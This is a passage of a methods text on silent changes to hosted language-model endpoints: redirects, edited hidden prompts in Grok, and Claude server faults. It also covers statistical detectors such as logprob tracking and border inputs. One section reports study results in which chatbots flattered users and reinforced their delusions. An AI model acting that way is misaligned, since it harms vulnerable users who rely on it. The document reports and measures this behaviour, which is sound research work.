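A provider can change an endpoint without telling users, and sometimes without anyone at the company knowing. Documented cases include replaced models, edited hidden instructions and server faults. Each kind of change tends to leave different traces in a researcher's data.

### An old name for a different model

On January 29, 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts downloadable models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to another model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Its *Changelog* lists the redirect under that date. Scripts using the old name still received answers, so researchers who didn't read the changelog had no obvious reason to suspect a change.

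Under the policy in Together AI's *Deprecations*, the company gives three days' notice and then redirects a model name to an upgrade, meaning a model of materially the same lineage with targeted improvements. It treats a release with larger differences, such as a shift from text to multimodal input, as a new model and leaves customers to switch themselves, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". The Mistral redirect is hard to reconcile with this rule. The replacement has 14 billion weights instead of 7 billion, and NVIDIA's *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512* (2025) describes it as having vision capabilities. Together AI nevertheless lists it as "Same lineage, upgraded version".

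Even a redirect that follows Together AI's policy could spoil a study. Safety tuning can count as an upgrade if it doesn't noticeably affect the outputs, but a researcher measuring refusals may care about changes that the company considers too small to matter.

On February 25, only 27 days after the redirect, Together AI withdrew the replacement from its serverless service, in which customers share the company's machines. A study with waves in mid-January and mid-February would have measured two different models under one name. It isn't clear what a third wave in March would have reached, because *Deprecations* still lists the redirect as active.

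Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the redirect from outside by sending short prompts every day and finding a lasting change in the answers. The changelog then showed the likely cause. They also found changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and suspect similar swaps because Together AI had redirected that model on January 23. The evidence for those swaps is weaker, because a redirect at one company doesn't show what another did.

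Replacing a whole model usually changes many things at once, including accuracy, style and answer length. The input token count is a particularly useful clue because it should always be the same for an identical prompt. A sudden difference suggests a new tokenizer, a new template or added hidden text. An unchanged count is only weak evidence against a replacement, because related models often share a tokenizer.

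Mistral AI released the replacement in December 2025, so it was probably also trained on more recent text than its predecessor. Without a stated date, it may answer as if the year were later and more often recommend replacing the laptop. A redirect could therefore look like a response to the date even if neither model received a date.

### A reversal behind an alias

Customers who use an alias should expect the model to change, but they may not know when or by how much. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking, found a large change behind the alias gpt-5-chat-latest between mid-August and early October 2025.

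In each conversation, another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Graders then looked for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The researchers compared their October results with those of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, on the same 14 opening prompts.

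In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a margin Kirgis and colleagues describe as the same order of magnitude. GPT-5 did the grading behind both ratios. Human graders of the October conversations found a smaller margin, with average strengths per turn of 5.05 for helpful and 1.95 for harmful behaviour. The standard errors were 0.80 and 0.65, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, although nobody ran the test twice in the same week to check.

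Kirgis and colleagues don't identify a cause. The most likely one is a new model, since OpenAI states in documentation they quote that the alias "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in October that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. They go too far in concluding that behaviour changed while the version stayed the same, because only the name is known to have stayed the same.

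Hidden instructions or filters could also have contributed. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o through the API and in the ChatGPT interface, which OpenAI presents as using the same model. Harmful behaviour averaged 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the interface, where the model also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. If the weights were the same, other parts of the system can have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

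The method may have changed too. SpiralBench's creator ran the August test, and the Princeton-led team ran the October one. ChatGPT-4o's results through the API stayed roughly the same, which is evidence against a general change in the method. But the simulated user, Kimi-K2, was also a hosted model. Together AI lists a redirect from Kimi-K2 to Kimi-K2-0905, and Kirgis and colleagues used Kimi through OpenRouter without specifying a version. A different simulated user might have affected GPT-5 more than ChatGPT-4o, because ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions in almost any case.

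The design also can't rule out the date as a cause, because GPT-5's API was supplying a hidden date in August 2025 and this alias may have received one too. Differences between plausible dates had much smaller effects in the controlled experiments, but none of those experiments used long conversations, in which each reply becomes part of the next input and a small initial difference can grow. The reversal in behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed as drastically.

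### Edited instructions in Grok

Someone with the right access can edit a model's hidden instructions without retraining the model or getting the company's approval. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI attributed two of the three Grok incidents of 2025 to such edits by rogue employees. A promise to keep an endpoint stable gives little protection against changes the provider did not authorise.

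All three incidents affected Grok on the platform X. A Grok model called through the API may have had different hidden instructions and behaved as before, so stable answers from the API would not have shown that the chatbot on X was stable.

An edit to a model's hidden instructions often affects only part of its behaviour. If someone adds a line about one political subject, answers on that subject may change overnight while arithmetic scores stay the same. Restoring the old text can reverse the change just as quickly. Researchers are more likely to notice such an edit if their prompts cover many subjects. The input token count may also jump if the provider includes hidden text in it. Fine-tuning can cause narrow changes too, so the pattern of answers alone doesn't prove that someone edited the instructions.

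### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them all to infrastructure. The dates below are for Anthropic's own API.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers to misrouted requests | Fix deployed September 4, rollout complete by September 16 |
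| Wrong configuration on some servers | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Rolled back September 2 |
| Error in selecting likely tokens | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

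The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens. At first, this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

A fix for an earlier bug exposed the token-selection fault. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 for requests at temperature 0. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most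 probable tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The shortcut failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That rules out a deliberate policy, but batch size depends on traffic, so a bug like this could still make quality vary with the time of day.

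Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on September 12 that it had found the causes. The full explanation followed on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began. A researcher who collected data in late August would have had to analyse it without this information or reanalyse it later.

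As part of the repairs, Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact method and switched some operations to 32-bit numbers. It warned that this could slightly alter which tokens remained available for sampling. The serving setup in October therefore differed slightly from the one in July, even though all three faults had been introduced and fixed in between.

A researcher who saves only whether each answer was correct can easily lose the traces of such faults, because a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence is then recorded only as a wrong answer. Comparing platforms can also help reveal these faults. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, so the same model name was far more reliable there than on Anthropic's own API.

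### Old and new answers in the same wave

Companies often release a change to a small share of traffic first, so that they can stop if something goes wrong. Anthropic calls the first recipients "canary" groups. During a partial rollout, two requests sent a second apart can reach different versions. If a share $w$ of requests reaches the new version, the probability of a given answer is

$$p=(1-w)\,p_{\text{old}}+w\,p_{\text{new}}$$

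and the average changes by only $w$ times the full difference. Suppose that misrouting lowered a model's accuracy by 20 points on the affected requests. At a share of 0.8 percent, the average would fall by 0.16 points, which almost no study could detect. At 16 percent it would fall by 3.2 points, still too little to detect reliably with 500 answers per wave.

This calculation assumes the provider assigns each request to a server independently. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server. If all 500 requests in a wave stuck together, the wave's average would have a 16 percent chance of falling by the full 20 points and would otherwise not change. The usual standard error, which treats the answers as independent, would greatly understate this uncertainty. Sticky routing also helps explain why some of Anthropic's users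 complained of serious problems while others noticed nothing.

A mixture of the old and new versions can be impossible to recognise from a single yes-or-no question. If the old version says yes 70 percent of the time and the new version 50 percent, an even split produces 60 percent yes answers, the same as one model that says yes 60 percent of the time. More detailed records can separate the versions, because the answers may fall into two groups by length or format, or the logprobs may form two clusters. Asking several questions in the same conversation can also help, because sticky routing makes it likely that the same version answers all of them.

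A gradual rollout can also make an abrupt change look like slow drift. If the provider increases the new version's share of requests from 10 percent to 100 percent over two weeks, the daily average moves steadily although neither version changes. A hidden date that advances each day could produce a similar curve. Two distinct kinds of answer on the same day would favour the rollout explanation, since requests sent at the same hour would normally receive the same date.

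### What providers disclose

A dated name is a promise about part of the system. The major providers' statements about fixed versions differ in what they cover.

| Provider | Weights | Hidden instructions | Serving setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No updates under an existing name | Not mentioned separately, though it promises not to change the "configuration" | Router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change |
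| OpenAI | Snapshots lock in a version | No explicit promise | No explicit promise |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | No explicit promise | No explicit promise |
| Together AI | Can redirect a name to an upgrade after three days' notice | A change that noticeably affects outputs counts as a new model | No explicit promise |

None of these statements guarantees that all three will stay the same. Anthropic's is the most specific, but it explicitly excludes the kind of routing change that caused problems in 2025.

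OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code returned with individual answers, can reveal changes that the model name doesn't. Researchers can group answers by code and compare them, which is especially useful during a partial rollout. But OpenAI's description of the code doesn't mention hidden instructions, so an unchanged code doesn't prove that those instructions stayed the same. Researchers should save the code with every answer, along with the model name in the response and the token counts.

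Changelogs mainly record deliberate changes, and even those records can be incomplete. Together AI says all changes appear in *Deprecations*, but its list of removed models omits MiniMax-M2.5, which its changelog records as withdrawn on May 1, 2026. The changelog dates the removal of Mixtral-8x7B to April 14, but the list dates it to April 16. The changelog also records a January redirect from GLM-4.6 to GLM-4.7 that no longer appears among the active redirects. Researchers should save copies of both pages during each wave and treat the published dates as accurate only to within a few days.

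Retirement notices are clearer, but they can leave too little time to finish a study. Together AI gives two or three weeks' notice for most models and less than a day for preview models. It added four language models to its serverless service in February 2026 and removed all four by the end of June. A researcher who planned six monthly waves with any of them would have had to stop early or change models.

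Some retired models remain available on a dedicated endpoint, a machine that the customer rents. Using one avoids Together AI's redirects, but switching to it mid-study can itself change the serving setup. When the company removed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo in October 2026, it told customers to deploy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead, without the "Turbo" serving variant. Researchers who plan to move should run both endpoints side by side before the old one closes to measure the difference.

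## Tests that detect a changed endpoint

Providers don't announce every change, so researchers have built *change detectors*, which test whether outputs that an endpoint produced at two different times could have come from the same distribution. Of three such detectors, model equality testing needs only ordinary answers from the API, logprob tracking needs log probabilities, and border-input tracking needs a temperature at or near zero.

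### Comparing sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start with two sets of answers to the same prompts, which can come from one endpoint in March and June. They measure the similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$ with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the tokens at position $i$ match and 0 if they don't, and $L$ is the maximum length. For each prompt, the researcher averages this similarity over pairs of March answers, over pairs of June answers, and over pairs with one answer from each month. These averages give the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

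$$\mathrm{MMD}=\bar k_{\text{March}}+\bar k_{\text{June}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{between}}$$

If nothing has changed, a March answer resembles the June answers as much as it resembles other March answers, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the chance of a yes to the laptop question is 70 percent in March and 45 percent in June. Two March answers match 58 percent of the time, two June answers match 50.5 percent, and a March answer matches a June answer 48 percent. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.48, or 0.125.

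An MMD calculated from samples is rarely zero, even when the endpoint hasn't changed. A *permutation test* estimates how large it gets by chance. The researcher mixes the answers from both months, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. In the laptop study, with fourteen yeses in March and nine in June, about one shuffle in five would produce a gap that large, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

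The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so the test is sensitive to changes in format. If a model starts its answers with an extra "Sure", every later word shifts by one position, and two otherwise identical answers may no longer match anywhere. The test can also miss a change in how words combine. For example, the MMD is zero between a model that answers "yes, replace" half the time and "no, keep" the other half, and a model that answers "yes, keep" and "no, replace" equally often.

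Gao and colleagues tried the test on downloadable models that they had altered in known ways, such as by quantization or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. Each model continued 25 Wikipedia extracts by up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected the alterations in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It was much less likely to detect a change when the only alteration was storing numbers with 16 bits instead of 32.

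The test could detect a change even when its prompts were on a different subject. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of code. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change from Wikipedia continuations in more than half of the trials.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Comparing logprobs can reveal a small change in a probability with far fewer requests than counting answers. If the chance of a yes fell from 70 to 69 percent, a researcher counting answers would need about 33,000 in each month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The same change would move the logprob of "yes" from −0.357 to −0.371. If that logprob normally varied between requests with a standard deviation of 0.01, ten requests in each month would put the two averages about three standard errors apart.

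Logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025, uses this advantage.

1. Send one short prompt $N$ times in each period. Ask for a single token of output and the logprobs of the most likely tokens.
2. APIs usually return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may appear in some lists and not in others. Where it is missing, give it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
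3. Average each token's logprob within each period.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two periods over all $m$ tokens that appeared in any list:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average logprobs in the two periods. A permutation test then shows how often a random regrouping of the responses gives an $S$ at least as large.

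The method works even when the logprob varies from request to request, because the permutation test compares the shift in the averages with that ordinary variation. The prompt doesn't need to be carefully chosen either, since the single letter "x" worked almost as well as prompts of up to 33 tokens. Chauvin and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, so the effects spread to unrelated inputs.

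### Watching for broken ties

Researchers can detect small changes even in endpoints that return no logprobs if they pick the right prompts. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues proposed using *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first output token.

The temperature formula explains why ties help. If the logits of two leading tokens differ by $\Delta$, the higher one has a probability of

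$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

With an exact tie, $p$ is 50 percent. If an update then raises one logit by 0.01, $p$ becomes 50.2 percent at temperature 1, but 73 percent at temperature 0.01. A low temperature hides the same shift if one token's logit is already 0.5 higher, because at temperature 0.01 that token is sampled practically every time, both before and after the update.

At temperature 0, rounding differences between requests determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model returns, so repeating a prompt can produce both. To find such prompts, called border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73 percent had at least one border input among the first thousand single-token prompts.

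The researcher then collects $n_1$ reference answers to each border input and later $n_2$ new ones. The simplest test reports a change if a token appears in one set but not in the other. If $k$ tokens are equally likely and the endpoint has not changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tied tokens and 50 reference answers, the first term is negligible. With three new answers, the second term is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent, which is the chance that three draws from an even tie all agree. Ten new answers reduce it to about 0.2 percent. A missed change is far less likely, because if an update leaves only one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only if all 50 reference answers happened to be that token.

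Chauvin and colleagues take three answers to each of five prompts instead of many answers to one prompt. For each prompt they calculate the total variation distance, which for two tokens is the change in one token's share, and they average the five distances. If the reference answers are evenly split, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. The average can reach 0.5 by chance only if every prompt produces three identical answers, which happens about one time in a thousand.

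Real prompts won't fit these figures exactly. If one token has a 90 percent chance and the other has 10, three new answers will all agree 73 percent of the time, and the simplest test would raise a false alarm each time they did. The distance is less affected, because three answers with the common token differ from the reference by only 0.1. The calculations also assume that the answers are independent, but requests sent seconds apart may run under similar server conditions, and rounding could then break the tie the same way each time.

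### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

Nobody outside the provider knows for certain when a commercial endpoint has changed, so it is hard to tell how many changes a detector misses. Chauvin and colleagues therefore created TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered copies of downloadable models. They fine-tuned some copies for 1 to 512 steps, removed a fraction of the weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The 2025 paper covers 290 altered copies of five models, and the 2026 paper uses nine models and a wider range of changes.

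The usual accuracy measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Detector | Paper | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
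| Model equality testing, temperature 1 | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 0 | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border-input tracking | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The tests differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The 95 percent confidence intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the two may be about equally accurate over the whole benchmark. Results from different papers are also not strictly comparable, because the sets of altered models differ.

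The 14 cents a year covers only one request per hour, but each comparison in the benchmark used ten responses from before the change and ten from after. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. The price of border-input tracking already includes all fifteen of its hourly requests, so the difference in cost between the two methods is much smaller than it appears in the table.

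Logprob tracking did best on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions were reliable only once one in 16 had been removed, and equality testing only once half had. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, for which border-input tracking still had an AUC of 0.87. All the methods tested in 2025 struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights. After one step, LoRA moved a small Qwen model only about a three-thousandth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

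A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable as an hourly monitor. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector run 8,760 times a year would raise about 88 false alarms on an endpoint that never changed. Monitoring real endpoints therefore requires a much stricter threshold, which loses some of the sensitivity measured in the benchmark.

### What monitoring of real endpoints found

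Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025, though the tracking period varied by endpoint. At each hour, they compared the previous 24 responses with the next 24. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which they calculated from 100 earlier values. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

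| Provider | Endpoints | Combined tracking time | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| Seven other companies | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, but each host chooses its own hardware, software and precision, so an endpoint can still change. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, against about 1.1 for the seven other companies. One of Azure's changes was on gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, so a model's record on its developer's own API may not match its record on other hosts.

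The changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some alarms may not reflect a change in behaviour. On one Chutes endpoint, the token names changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

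OpenAI's zero count is only limited evidence that its endpoints did not change. With no events in 6.9 years of combined tracking, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The alarm also required a large change, since an $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. If an API returned only "yes" and "no", a shift from 70 to 45 percent yeses would give an $S$ of 0.52 and raise no alarm.

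Chauvin and colleagues tracked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change. That period includes the three months in which Tschisgale and Wulff reported daily and weekly rhythms in the same snapshot. The absence of an alarm is evidence against a large, lasting change to the snapshot, but very weak evidence against small rhythms. The threshold was high, and each comparison was between two 24-hour windows, so a steady daily rhythm would contribute equally to both and cancel out.

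Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days by sending border inputs once a day, and found changes on eight. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. One of the eight changes, the redirect from Mistral to Ministral, appears in Together AI's changelog.

Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier monitoring. Endpoints, dates and thresholds differed, so this is poor evidence that changes became more frequent. The four-day rule excludes short faults, such as the configuration error that affected Claude Opus 4 for about three days.

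An older audit reported a more alarming figure, but it did not measure change over time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints that served Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 produced different distributions. A host that had served the same quantized model since launch would fail this audit, even though it would be stable in a repeated study. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

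The cheap detectors don't work on some endpoints. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide logprobs or allow a custom temperature, which rules out both logprob tracking and border inputs at temperature 0. A provider can also start blocking the requests a detector needs during a study. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, although its own API still accepted them.

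### Weak changes, mixtures and serving software

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether users could detect a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model. With smaller models, equality testing detected quantization in fewer than 20 percent of trials and usually in about 5 percent, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median of 77.4 percent, but their median also covered larger models and watermarks. They also estimated chance variation by drawing extra reference samples, which can give the test more power than shuffling. Even with these differences, the disagreement is large, and equality testing's low score on TinyChange at temperature 1 fits Cai and colleagues' result better.

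On larger models, the test worked better until the provider mixed the two versions. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, the detection rate again fell to about 5 percent. The formula for the MMD explains why mixtures are so hard to detect. If a share $w$ of the answers comes from a new distribution $Q$ and the rest from the old distribution $P$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-w)P+wQ\big)=w^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

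because the MMD is a squared distance. A share of 20 percent leaves only 4 percent of the full value. A partial rollout produces the same kind of mixture without any intent to deceive, so equality testing may miss a rollout until most requests reach the new version. In logprob tracking, a token's average shifts in proportion to $w$, which leaves 20 percent of the full shift.

Other simple checks were no better at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to 50 percent. Benchmark scores also barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU before quantization and 77.8 percent after 8-bit quantization.

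Differences in serving software can produce the opposite error. Cai and colleagues asked several APIs and local copies of two models for the most likely answer to each of 100 prompts, and no API's answers matched the local ones exactly. Logprobs also shifted when they changed the serving program or the type of chip. They conclude that an equality test can wrongly flag an honest provider for substituting a model. In a repeated study, a new serving program is a real change to the endpoint, so an alarm would be correct, but it would be a mistake to report the change as a new model.

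### An alarm without a cause

Logprob tracking can signal that an endpoint has changed but cannot identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues count edited system prompts, new chips and quantized weights as changes because any of them could affect a user's results. They propose the method as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

The size of the difference a test detects is also only a rough guide to how much it matters for a study. Gao and colleagues compared hosts of the same models on a coding test and found that the MMD accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy difference. Some pairs of endpoints had very different outputs but nearly the same score, often because both failed most problems in different ways.

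A detector can also miss a change that affects a study. If a provider adds a filter that acts only on medical questions, the response to "x" could stay the same while the answers in a study of medical advice change completely. Researchers can reduce this risk by running equality tests on the study's own prompts alongside a cheaper monitor.

### How an inserted date affects the detectors

The detectors test whether the output distribution has changed, which can result from a new input as well as a new model. If the provider adds the current date to the prompt, the model receives a different input each day even though the researcher always sends "x". None of these papers tests this case, so the effects described below are inferences from how the detectors work.

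The closest evidence is an audit in which Karvonen and colleagues compared five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy. Three companies' answers diverged from the local copy's more than the others did, and two of these companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt. The researchers think this probably explains much of the divergence, though they did not separate its effect from that of other differences. Text that the user never wrote can therefore plausibly trigger a detector, but changing a whole template alters more text than changing one line with a date.

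Comparing each day with a fixed reference should cause false alarms, for the same reason that Lynch's t-test understated the uncertainty in the winter-break test. The wording of each date may shift a token's average logprob, and the permutation test does not allow for this because all responses from one day share the same date. If these daily shifts and the fluctuation between single responses both had a standard deviation of 0.01, then with ten responses per day, about half of all pairs of days would differ significantly at the 5 percent level, even if the weights never changed. The distributions would really differ, but because of the date rather than an update. Collecting more responses would produce more false alarms, since it averages out the fluctuation but not the shifts.

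A threshold based on past variation has a different weakness. In the 2025 monitoring, the daily jumps would be part of the history that sets the threshold, so they would seldom raise an alarm, but they would make a real update harder to detect. If $S$ normally had a standard deviation of 0.02, an update would have to raise it by 0.24 to pass the 12-standard-deviation threshold alone. If the date increased the standard deviation to 0.1, the update would have to raise $S$ by 1.2. Because that study also had a separate minimum of 1.0, the date would reduce its sensitivity only by pushing the standard deviation above about 0.08.

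The date would also leave a daily pattern in $S$. When the boundary between the two 24-hour windows falls at midnight UTC, each window contains a single date. When it falls at noon, each contains half of one date and half of the next, so the windows share the middle date. If the shifts are independent from day to day, the date's contribution to $S$ should typically be twice as large at midnight as at noon.

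Border inputs would probably be affected most, because a prompt that is nearly tied under one date may not be tied under the next. Chauvin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that these ties are fragile. A border input at one company was only 2.4 times as likely as another prompt to be a border input for the same model at a different company. On an endpoint with an inserted date, the average distance could exceed 0.5 the day after the reference was collected and then stay high or fluctuate. The rule that requires four quiet days before a change would then rarely report a change, even after a real update.

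Equality testing at temperature 1 should react least to a change in date, unless the prompts elicit text that depends on the date. The same low sensitivity makes the test miss small updates, so low sensitivity is not a reason to prefer it.

An advancing date is a poor explanation for most of the changes that the monitoring reported, because the alarm rules were more likely to flag a single large jump after a stable period. However, that pattern could also come from a host switching to a template with a fixed date, or from a model that behaves differently from a particular date onwards.

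Researchers can adapt a detector to an endpoint that inserts the date. They can compare only responses from the same UTC day, such as morning and evening ones. This holds the date fixed, but it misses updates that arrive around midnight and may pick up differences in server load. They can also compare the change in responses at each midnight with the changes at earlier midnights. If the date is the only cause and the changes are otherwise alike, the latest of 20 has a 5 percent chance of being the largest. An unusually large change would suggest an update, but the first day of a new month or year might also produce one, because more of the date's text changes.

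## Separating the date from the update by varying them independently

A change detector can show that an endpoint's output changed between March and June, but not whether a model update or the later date caused the change. A *crossed design* separates the two by varying the stated date and the call date independently. In both March and June, the researcher asks the same questions twice, once with the stated date set to March and once with it set to June.

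### Splitting the change exactly

Let $Y(d,t)$ be the average behaviour, such as the refusal rate, when the stated date is $d$ and the call date is $t$. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for March 10 and June 10. An ordinary study measures $Y(d_2,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_1)$. Subtracting and adding $Y(d_1,t_2)$, the June endpoint's behaviour under the March date, gives

$$Y(d_2,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_1)=\underbrace{\big[Y(d_2,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_2)\big]}_{\text{date effect at }t_2}+\underbrace{\big[Y(d_1,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_1)\big]}_{\text{update effect at }d_1}$$

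This split needs no assumptions because the extra term cancels. The terms in the first bracket differ only in the stated date, and those in the second differ only in the call date. The "update effect" therefore includes everything on the provider's side that differed between the two call dates, including announced updates and server load.

The researcher could also split the change using $Y(d_2,t_1)$, the March endpoint's behaviour under the June date. That gives a date effect at $t_1$ and an update effect at $d_2$. The two splits agree only if the date has the same effect on both endpoints. The difference between the two date effects is the *interaction*:

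$$I=\big[Y(d_2,t_2)-Y(d_1,t_2)\big]-\big[Y(d_2,t_1)-Y(d_1,t_1)\big]$$

Three of the four combinations are enough for the first split, and the researcher can collect the extra one in June. Measuring the interaction also requires the March endpoint's answers under the June date. The researcher has to collect these in March, before knowing whether they will matter, unless the provider still serves the March version in June under a snapshot name.

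No published study seems to have varied the two dates independently on a hosted endpoint. Sanz-Guerrero et al. and Zahran et al. varied the stated date on models they ran themselves, while Chauvin et al. tracked hosted endpoints over time without varying the stated date.

### A refusal study with four cells

Suppose a researcher collects 500 answers for each combination, or cell, and counts refusals. The rates below are invented and rounded to the nearest half a percentage point.

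| | Stated date March 10 | Stated date June 10 | Date effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called in March | 20.0% | 20.5% | 0.5 points |
| Called in June | 27.0% | 35.0% | 8.0 points |
| Update effect | 7.0 points | 14.5 points | |

An ordinary study would contain only the top left and bottom right cells and find a 15-point rise in refusals. Under the March date, the June endpoint refused 27 percent of the requests, so 7 of the 15 points came from the provider's side and 8 from the date. A researcher who attributed the whole rise to an update would have estimated the update's effect at more than twice its actual size.

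If the answers are independent, the variance of a comparison is the sum of its cells' variances. The standard error of the interaction is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8+0.205\times0.795+0.27\times0.73+0.35\times0.65}{500}}\approx 0.039$$

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise | 15.0 points | 2.8 | 9.5 to 20.5 |
| Update effect under the March date | 7.0 points | 2.7 | 1.8 to 12.2 |
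| Date effect in June | 8.0 points | 2.9 | 2.3 to 13.7 |
| Date effect in March | 0.5 points | 2.5 | −4.5 to 5.5 |
| Interaction | 7.5 points | 3.9 | −0.1 to 15.1 |

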